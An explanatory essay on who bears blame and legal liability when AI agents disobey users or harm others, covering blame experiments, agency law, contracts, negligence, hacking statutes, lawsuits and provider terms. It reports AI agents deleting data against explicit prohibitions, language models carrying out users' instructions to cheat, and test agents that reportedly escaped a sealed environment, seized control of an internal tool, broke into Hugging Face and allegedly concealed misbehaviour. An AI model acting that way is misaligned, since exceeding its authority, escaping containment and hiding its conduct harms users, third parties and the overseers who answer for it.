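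Blaming an AI doesn't always reduce the blame on its developer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who justified their ratings by saying that machines can be blamed tended to blame the developer more, while those who said that blaming a machine makes no sense tended to blame the developer less. Perhaps the first group was simply more willing to blame everyone.

People can also assign responsibility to something they don't think of as a responsible party. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants considered a human user less responsible for an outcome when an AI assistant was on than when it was off, yet they mostly described the assistant as a tool. Jason Lemkin's complaint about Replit contained the same tension.

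### If the user had forbidden it

In Carro and Lagnado's stories, Brown orders the AI to hack a bank, leaves it to choose a method or gives it no task at all, but he never forbids the hack. Searches of PubMed, a preprint archive and the web found no experiment in which the user had forbidden the harmful act, though one may exist. The closest is *When Robots Say No* (2025), in which a human gives a robot an unsafe command, and the robot obeys, refuses out of concern for people, or refuses and proposes something safer. Participants then rate the robot for blame, trust and other qualities. These ratings can show how people judge a machine that disobeys for a good reason, but not how they judge a user whose reasonable order the machine broke.

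A prohibition might not reduce Brown's blame below 45. It would make it even clearer that he didn't choose the crime, and choice seems to drive these ratings. But like the photographer's order, it would also show that he had thought of the danger, and some participants might wonder why he used the system anyway.

Researchers could test this by adding a prohibition to the story for half the participants and, independently, telling half of all participants that Brown knew the AI sometimes ignored such instructions. If the prohibition reduced Brown's blame only when he didn't know this, participants would be judging whether it was reasonable to rely on the instruction, as we did with the photographer.

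The harm in these stories also falls on the bank and its clients. In many real cases, including Lemkin's and Summer Yue's, it falls on the user. People might sympathize with a user who has lost data, or they might think the user deserved it, and Brown's ratings don't show which.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had "limited control" over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

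One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and more water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the operators switched off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. Over a third of the core melted.

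Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but they were working with misleading information from a badly designed control room, in a plant whose managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters. The plant's designers and managers had more control over these conditions than the operators did.

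Elish's cases show that this pattern occurs, but she chose them to illustrate it, so they can't show how common it is. Experiments on cars that share control with a driver provide a better test. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that had been driving itself for a long time, then suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. The driver was paying attention in some versions, and using the entertainment system or daydreaming in others.

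Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. They held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, and didn't shift any responsibility to them when the driver was less able to react. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or had started thinking about dinner.

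Beckers and colleagues consider this a mismatch, because people's responsibility should reflect how much they can control the outcome. Participants could reply that drivers are responsible for staying alert, just as a drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drink. This reply is fairly convincing for the driver who reads the news, but much less so for one whose mind wanders after a long stretch with nothing to do. It doesn't explain why participants held the attentive driver mainly responsible.

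*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that participants gave the occupants of fully autonomous cars some of the blame for crashes, even though the occupants had no control. Participants may have thought the occupants accepted a risk by getting in. They also blamed a car's software less when a human shared control than when the car drove itself entirely. So a company can reduce the blame on its system by adding a human supervisor, even if the supervisor can do little.

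Other evidence suggests the opposite. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a robot and a human. They usually blamed the human when the human operated the robot, and the robot when it was autonomous and the human only monitored it.

The results may differ because the car prompted its driver to act. If so, an agent's confirmation step could have a large effect on blame. A user who clicks "yes" on an unreadable command resembles the driver who had a moment to take over, while a user whose agent never requested confirmation resembles the person monitoring the robot. This is a guess, because the experiments involved different machines.

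Treating every user as a crumple zone would also be a mistake. Blaming Crane for not stopping the deletion in time is the error that Elish describes, but criticizing his backups is fair.

### Delegating a dishonest task

In the experiments on blame so far, participants judged someone else's actions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people themselves behave when they delegate. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and were paid for the numbers they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

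Others had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they specified what the machine should report for each number, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a second study in which people could choose whether to delegate.

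Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial made cheating feel less bad because participants didn't have to spell it out. In the bank story, observers blamed Brown much less for setting a goal than for ordering a crime, and setting a goal was also how people got machines to cheat most often. The cases differ, since Brown's request was harmless as far as we know from the story, while people who turned the dial towards profit could guess what would follow. But someone who wants an agent to break a rule can avoid blame by setting an ambitious target and leaving the method open. They might look better still if they added a prohibition merely as an excuse, like the delivery manager's order to obey the speed limit.

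In two further studies, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines for more of it than other people. In the other task, participants reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

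Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, an employee might refuse a manager's dishonest order, and a manager who gives the order to an AI agent instead may lose that check.

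Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings for the models. The most effective was a specific prohibition at the end of the user's instructions, which stated that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". It worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, but usually didn't eliminate the cheating. This gives some support to users who rely on a specific prohibition, although the prohibition in this experiment had to counteract a request to cheat, which an honest user wouldn't make.

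It is less clear whether delegating to a machine makes people feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. They explain participants' behavior by suggesting that delegation makes cheating feel less wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly.

*Don't blame me* (2026) has more direct evidence about people who oversee an AI's decisions. Its participants felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. They deliberately did nothing in just 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't resolve the situation. In contrast, Beckers and colleagues' participants held drivers responsible even when they thought the drivers had little ability to act. A user who approved an agent's bad command might therefore feel that there was no real choice, while the people judging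 that user think there was. Neither impression shows whether the user had a real choice, so it would be better to find out what alternatives the software offered.

### What blame ratings can't settle

Carro and Lagnado found that participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime, and they write that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap". But the responsibility gap is a claim about who *deserves* blame. Philosophers who believe in it can accept that people will find someone to blame, and may even worry that this person could be a scapegoat. If every participant in a study blamed a user for a deletion the user could neither foresee nor prevent, we would learn something important about public opinion, but the user still wouldn't deserve the blame.

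Ratings from these experiments also can't serve as shares of responsibility. In the first bank study, the average blame ratings for Brown and the AI add up to more than 120, because participants rated each separately. Converting those ratings to percentages would assign Brown about 36% of the blame, though nobody asked participants to divide it. The stories also state facts that investigators of a real incident have to establish, such as what the user asked for and whether the developer tested the system.

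The experiments are more useful for checking a verdict. Someone judging Lemkin's case could imagine that a human contractor had wiped the database during the freeze, and see whether Lemkin still seems as much to blame. They could then retell the incident without the word "rogue", or describe Replit's product first as one system and then as several parts. A contractor differs from an agent in ways that matter, including the ability to take on some of the blame, so a change of verdict there may be justified. But if the verdict changes when only the wording does, it depended on how someone told the story.

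## Legal liability when the agent harms someone else

Long before AI agents existed, courts had to decide who pays when an employee injures a stranger by doing something the employer had forbidden. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn omnibus pulled across the road to block a rival's omnibus, which overturned. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other omnibuses, and it argued that it couldn't be liable for an act it had prohibited. Most of the judges disagreed because the company employed the man to drive its omnibus and compete for passengers, and he was doing that job, however badly, when he caused the accident. One of them, Willes, observed that an employer could otherwise escape liability by giving its staff secret instructions, and that an injured person had practically no hope of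 recovering money from an omnibus driver.

Under this rule, called vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. The rule has limits. In 1834 another English judge said that a master isn't liable for a servant who goes "on a frolic of his own". In 1900 the same omnibus company escaped liability when a conductor, whose job didn't include driving, drove an omnibus and injured someone. An order therefore protects the employer if it defines the job, but not if it only tells the employee how to do it. It can be hard to tell which kind of order an employer has given. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had forbidden its milkmen to let children help on their rounds. It was still liable when a milkman's careless driving injured a 13-year-old helper, because the boy was helping to deliver the dairy's milk.

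An employer that has paid the stranger can then try to recover the money from the employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American case law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, requires an agent to stay within the authority given by the principal, the person the agent acts for, and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it to the principal. Employers seldom sue ordinary staff over accidents because staff usually can't pay, but employers can dismiss them, which gives staff a reason to obey.

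When an AI agent disobeys, the person harmed can still bring a claim against the user, though not always on the same terms as against an employer. But the user can't then sue the agent, as an employer might sue an employee. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't make it more obedient. Any claim the user has must be against a company that made or sold the agent, and whether it succeeds may depend on a contract that the company wrote.

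### Why a program can't go on a frolic

Only a person can be an agent in the legal sense, so the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, concludes that a company can't defend itself by claiming that its AI agent went on a frolic of its own, because a tool has no separate business to pursue.

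That seems right, but the firm goes too far in adding that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". If a gardener's hedge trimmer throws its blade through a neighbour's window, the neighbour usually has to show that the gardener used or maintained it carelessly. If the gardener's employee carelessly breaks the window, the gardener has to pay even if the gardener did nothing wrong. So treating an AI agent as a tool removes the user's frolic defence, but the injured person also loses the easiest claim, which doesn't require showing that the user was at fault. A business that replaces an employee with an AI agent may therefore owe less to the people it injures.

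It also changes the legal effect of a prohibition. The omnibus company's printed instructions didn't help it, because nobody had to prove that the company was careless. If an injured stranger has to prove that the user was careless, the user can cite the prohibition in their defense.

Some scholars want to extend vicarious liability to AI. Cheong and colleagues think this wouldn't work well, because courts decide what belongs to a job partly by looking at human failings and motives, and an AI agent doesn't get drunk, grow tired or run personal errands. For example, American courts have treated drunkenness as within the scope of a seaman's employment but not a truck driver's.

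Courts could still ask whether the agent was doing its assigned job in a forbidden way, as they did with the omnibus driver. They would probably often find that it was, since agents in Lee and colleagues' tests most often cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule. Deciding who the employer is would be harder. The omnibus driver had one employer, whereas Cheong and colleagues list the companies that train the model, host it and build the agent, as well as the user who writes the prompt. The user assigns the job but may have no control over the training or hidden instructions that made the agent do it badly.

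### What agency law can still offer

Riedl and Desai find agency law useful despite these differences. A principal can't foresee every choice an agent will face, so the law gives the agent implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose a human agent has to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. One service costs $95 and another, less reliable, costs $75. The agent can reasonably choose the $95 service, because the principal set a limit and left the choice of service open. Riedl and Desai compare this with the familiar computer science problem of giving a machine an objective that leaves out much of what people want.

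Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't fulfil the duties that come with this authority. The duty to obey requires an agent to follow lawful instructions, refuse unlawful ones and tell the principal when it declines. AI agents miss instructions they should follow, carry out requests they should refuse, and can't reliably tell who is giving an order. The agent Ash made this last kind of mistake when it reset its own email setup at a stranger's request.

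The evidence on missed instructions doesn't quite show that AI agents can't obey. In Lee and colleagues' tests, several models almost never broke a rule the user had stated, and human employees also disobey sometimes. The argument about consequences is stronger, because a human agent who breaks a rule has to answer for it, while an AI agent would have no duty to pay for a failure, even if it had obeyed perfectly until then.

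Riedl and Desai also warn against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agency law offers a good way to decide what the user authorised, even if unstated, but it doesn't provide anyone to hold liable when the agent exceeds that authority.

One possible solution is to treat a company as the agent. Dickinson Wright reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. A company has money and a reputation to lose, so a duty of obedience could give it a reason to comply. But that case concerned the company's liability to an applicant, and didn't establish that the company owed its customer compensation whenever the software disobeyed.

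Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require AI agents to act transparently and in the user's best interest, according to a summary from his office (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes his aim as making agents operate like fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests first. Software can't pay damages for a breach, so the duty would have little effect unless a company were liable.

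### A $400 order on a $100 limit

An agent can also leave its user with a contract the user never wanted. Suppose a caterer tells an agent to buy napkins and spend at most $100. The agent orders $400 worth from a supplier's website, using the caterer's account and saved card. The caterer wants to cancel, but the supplier insists on being paid.

If the buyer had been a human agent, the outcome would depend largely on what the supplier had reason to believe. The same facts can produce a different outcome when the buyer is software:

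| The supplier's position | A human buyer overspent | An AI agent overspent |
|---|---|---|
| It had good reason to think the caterer had authorised the order | The caterer owes $400 and can claim its loss from the buyer | The caterer owes $400 and has no agent to claim from |
| It had no such reason, but didn't know about the limit | The caterer owes nothing, and the supplier can claim from the buyer | The law is less settled; if the caterer owes nothing, the supplier has no agent to claim from |
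| It knew about the $100 limit | The caterer owes nothing, and the supplier can't claim from the buyer | The caterer probably owes nothing |

The caterer is most likely in the first row. It gave the agent its account and card, and the supplier couldn't see a limit typed into a private chat. A human buyer in this position would have what lawyers call apparent authority. The caterer's private limit matters between the caterer and its buyer, but not to a supplier that had no reason to know about it. Willes made much the same point about secret instructions.

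For software, American lawyers would turn to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. The Act recognises contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no individual knew the terms. The drafters, who finished the Act in 1999, mainly had much simpler ordering systems in mind. But in their commentary they anticipated that programs might act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

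The Act lets people undo some mistakes. If a shopper types 400 instead of 4 and the seller's software gives no chance to correct it, the shopper may be able to cancel by acting promptly. That rule covers errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's program. The caterer typed the right limit and its own agent exceeded it, so the caterer would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake.

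The actual loss may be much less than $400. If the supplier accepts returns for a 15% fee, the caterer can send everything back and lose $60. If the caterer would have bought $400 of napkins over the year anyway, it may lose little except storage space. Riedl and Desai's simple rule would make a human buyer pay the $300 above the limit, but a court would presumably consider the value of the napkins the caterer kept.

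The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law dealt with this problem more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Under its provision on unexpected actions, the supplier can't rely on what the agent did if the caterer couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the caterer didn't expect it. These conditions are a sensible compromise, though a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

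If the agent typed "Budget: $100 maximum" into the order's comment box and then ordered $400 worth, the supplier would have good reason to know that something had gone wrong. If the order contained no hint of a limit, the supplier could safely rely on it. An order 40 times the caterer's usual size might also be enough warning, but one four times the usual size might just be for a wedding.

The first condition may give less protection to users who learn about their agents' failures, even though we want them to learn. For example, a caterer whose agent overspent twice last month could reasonably have expected it to happen again. Losing protection seems acceptable when the user could have set a $100 limit on the card, but harsh when the agent has only made a few unrelated mistakes.

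The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers and scholars, has drafted rules for consumers who make contracts through what it calls digital assistants. Broadly, the rules treat the assistant's acts as the consumer's but preserve the protections consumers have when they buy for themselves. In the European Union, these usually include 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason. A consumer whose assistant bought $400 worth of napkins could normally withdraw without proving that the assistant had disobeyed, but the caterer, as a business, wouldn't have this right.

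Warner's draft would require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. If that authorisation included the spending limit in a form the supplier's software could read, the supplier could reject the $400 order immediately. A supplier that accepted the order anyway would have a very weak claim to the extra money.

### When the user was careless

Most strangers an agent might harm have no contract with its user, so they usually sue for negligence. They must show that the user owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Courts weigh precautions in much the same way as under the Hand test.

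Suppose a bookshop lets an agent log into a distributor's stock system to check on a delivery, and tells it not to change anything. The agent cancels 40 other shops' orders. The bookshop can point to its instruction, and the distributor can reply that the shop should have used a read-only login. If the distributor didn't offer one, its own carelessness contributed to the loss. A court that put the loss at $50,000 and the distributor's share of the fault at 30% would typically award the distributor $35,000.

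The distributor may face another obstacle, because many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. It might do better to sue under its contract with the bookshop, if the shop had promised not to alter anything. Someone who breaks a contract usually has to pay even if they were careful. The rental businesses that lost their bookings in April could likewise first make a claim under their contracts with PocketOS, and a traveller left without a car could make one under their contract with the rental business. Unless the contract excluded such claims, each could do this without knowing whether Cursor, Anthropic or Railway was at fault.

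A stranger can also sue the agent provider or model developer for negligence. Cheong and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the same harmful output could result from poor testing, a risk the company knew about and ignored, or a reasonable trade-off, and an outsider can't tell which without the company's records. They suggest that courts could require a defendant that controls the evidence to prove it was not at fault. This seems fair when the company holds the only complete record of what its agent did, but it would be less fair to a user who could never see the hidden instructions.

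The best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him a refund. Air Canada suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

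Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. They probably will on similar facts, because a company that invites customers to rely on its chatbot has little ground to object when they do. But the case is less useful to someone whose files an agent has deleted. The tribunal based its decision on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It didn't decide that companies are always liable for what their software does, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. No one showed that the airline had told the chatbot never to promise such refunds, but Moffatt's claim would have been just as strong if it had, because he couldn't have known about the instruction.

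### Hacking that nobody intended

Liability under computer-crime law is usually harder to establish than negligence because it requires a guilty state of mind. Dickinson Wright explains that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. California's equivalent requires the defendant to act "knowingly and without permission".

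Suppose a market researcher tells an agent to collect competitors' published prices and never to log into anyone's account. The agent finds a competitor's password in a public file and uses it. The prohibition is good evidence that the researcher didn't intend the access. If the researcher had told the agent to "get the prices however you can", a prosecutor would have a better case. If the agent had used stray passwords every day for a week, and the researcher had read its reports and kept running it, the prohibition would count for much less, because the researcher would have known about the earlier logins and let the agent continue.

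The hardest current case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it meant to keep sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dickinson Wright quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises LASST's account. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents turned an internal software tool into a message board, reached the internet through it by May 26 and took administrator control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents attacked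 Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

These dates matter because OpenAI can know something only through people. If its staff understood by July 5 that agents had escaped and were attacking outside systems, restarting the tests begins to look like knowingly causing the next attack. If they thought they had fixed an internal fault, restarting them looks more like carelessness. Taking the tool offline shows that they knew something was wrong, but not how much they knew.

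LASST also relies on the agents' own text, some of which described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". This text helps show that the agents departed from their task, but it is less useful for proving what OpenAI knew. When a human agent learns something relevant on the job, the law usually treats the principal as knowing it too. If an AI agent is only a tool, that rule doesn't apply, and text that no employee had read wouldn't establish OpenAI's knowledge. So classifying AI agents as tools, which Dickinson Wright says works against companies, could help OpenAI here.

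### California's rule against blaming the AI

LASST answers the claim that the agents acted alone by citing AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law covers ordinary users as well as OpenAI. If the distributor sued the bookshop in California, the bookshop couldn't defend itself by arguing that its agent had cancelled the orders on its own. The law removes that one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the bookshop could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the cancellations were unforeseeable or that the distributor shared the fault. Its instruction to the agent would be relevant to whether it took care.

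AB 316's effect on claims that require knowledge is less clear. LASST would say that OpenAI can't avoid liability by pointing to its agents' autonomy. OpenAI could reply that it isn't raising a defence, because the plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and evidence that the agents acted without its knowledge shows that it didn't. OpenAI's answer seems stronger on the wording, but if courts accept it, AB 316 will have little effect in hacking cases where the company didn't know what its agents were doing.

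LASST faces another difficulty because, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices that cost them money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so LASST's theory is at least plausible. But AB 316 refers to an AI that harmed *the plaintiff*, and OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

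LASST wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to require changes to how the company develops AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As of mid-November, no published report described a ruling on LASST's claims.

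### Claims that don't depend on intent to hack

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI as well. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" of the escape. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them matters a lot for a claim that requires knowledge, but either may be enough to support the state's argument that the testing was unsafe.

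Bonta also argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that the company developed models that "fail to follow instructions" and conceal their misbehaviour. An agent's disobedience can therefore support a claim that the company misrepresented its safeguards, even if nobody at the company intended the agent to disobey.

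The state's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state weighs the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation proved. A public nuisance claim suits a danger spread across many potential victims, but it won't necessarily compensate the company whose servers the agents entered.

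According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these weren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Repeated escapes would still make another escape easier to foresee, provided they happened first and OpenAI's staff knew about them. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out over a challenge every major AI company has found. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but each company can more easily foresee a problem known throughout the industry. No court had ruled on the allegations by November 17.

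Four advocacy groups filed a broader case on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It lists several incidents, including a false report that an AI agent allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. That is far more than someone harmed by one false report could normally seek, and the groups will have to connect the remedy to an injury of their own.

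Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested at a conference on September 25 that when an agent causes harm, the developers who instructed it would be liable (*FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, Reuters report on CNA). He thinks companies and commentators should stop describing agents as if they had wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails had shown agents carrying out the instructions they were given.

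Ferguson's example assumes that the tool did what someone told it to do, so it doesn't settle who should pay when an agent does something its user forbade. In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have pursued an assigned goal by means that went beyond the assignment, so an audit trail could show both obedience and disobedience. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) describes the chairman as holding human operators accountable. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, but for most users of commercial agents, the developer and operator are different parties.

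The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended to hack anyone. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that consumer protection law covers the acts of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking law may not. He also recalls that two years earlier Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to penalising a developer because other people might misuse its product. That objection is compatible with FTC action against OpenAI, which was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face. It would be harder to reconcile with action against a developer whose customer had deployed its agent carelessly. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

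### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Two senators want to change the intent requirement. On October 1, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, were reported to have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, had not passed as of November 9, according to Dickinson Wright, so it creates no liability yet.

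MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences.

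Under the "had reason to know" standard, OpenAI could no longer defeat a claim just by showing that nobody at the company knew its agents had broken out, if it had reason to know they could hack and its safeguards were unreasonable. This is close to a negligence standard, and there is a good argument for using it to decide who compensates the victim. Using it for criminal punishment, which Murphy says could include prison for company heads, is more troubling because people generally go to prison for what they knew or intended, not for what they should have realised.

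The rule for operators is less clear, because recklessness normally means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, which a tool can't do. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the market researcher who forbade logins and gave the agent no passwords would have a good defense the first time it hacked a competitor. The researcher would not have a good defense if they had watched the agent use stray passwords all week, then repeated the prohibition and run it again with the same access.

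## What users can recover for their own losses

A user who has lost their own data or money can sue the agent provider for breach of contract, which a stranger can't do. The difficulty is that the provider wrote the contract. A lawyer would normally read it first, then consider claims for product liability and misleading advertising. If the agent spent money, the lawyer would also ask whether the user's bank could reverse the payment.

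Suppose an architecture practice pays $500 a month for an agent. A partner tells it to tidy the current project folders and not to touch the archive. The agent deletes the archive, which has no backup, and the practice has to spend $50,000 redrawing the plans it still needs.

### Who answers for the agent's acts under the contract

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as changing software or processing data. The user is responsible for "all Actions" and accepts that Actions may not "operate as you intended". These terms also cover some work use, because Anthropic's commercial terms don't apply to Claude Pro accounts, even those held by businesses.

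A user could argue that a forbidden deletion isn't an Action, since the definition refers to acts based on the user's inputs and the user's input was a prohibition. The argument is weak because the agent deleted the files while doing a job the user had given it, and an acceptance that acts may not go as intended seems to cover that.

Under the terms, users also should not rely on Actions without independently confirming their accuracy. This is reasonable advice for a paragraph, which a user can read before sending, but much less useful for a deletion, which the user can check only after the file is gone. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, attributes a similar clause to Replit, under which users are "solely responsible" for evaluating AI output before they use it. Jason Lemkin could have evaluated code that the agent showed him, but the agent ran the database command itself.

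Other companies' terms go further. Moltbook, a Meta-owned social network for AI agents, makes users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the actions they enable in them. OpenAI's clause is easier to defend because the builder chose what to connect.

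In November 2026 Dickinson Wright warned business customers that a large AI provider's updated commercial terms made them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm didn't name the provider, but the wording matches Meta's. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. The terms were due to take effect on October 30, and later on November 20, but never did. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* reports that Meta put them on hold, including the AI section, and that its March 2024 terms still apply.

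Meta's *Our Approach to Updating Our Commercial Terms of Service* (2026) attributes the pause to objections from news publishers and others about how the terms treated web crawlers, the programs that collect pages from websites. The pause may therefore not mean that Meta has changed its position on AI mistakes. Meta expects to consult again on revised terms in early 2027.

Meta's current terms for AI-generated advertisements make advertisers responsible for checking the material they use or post. The paused clause would have gone further. Search Engine Journal, citing Adweek, reports that it would have covered every change made by Meta's AI features, including features that Meta had switched on automatically. It is fair to hold an advertiser responsible for a picture it chose to publish, but much harder to justify holding it responsible for an edit it didn't request and may not have seen,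 even if it could have switched the feature off.

### What the provider promises about quality

A warranty is a promise in a contract about what a product is or does. According to National Law Review's *Client Alert*, software companies were often willing to promise that a product would perform substantially as its documentation described, but increasingly exclude AI features from that promise. The companies argue that the same prompt can produce different responses, so nobody can guarantee the result.

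A documentation warranty would help the architects a good deal. If the documentation described a setting that stopped the agent from deleting protected folders, they could compare that description with what happened and wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, however, customers take the service "as is", meaning with its faults, and Anthropic disclaims any promise that it is reliable or fit for a particular purpose.

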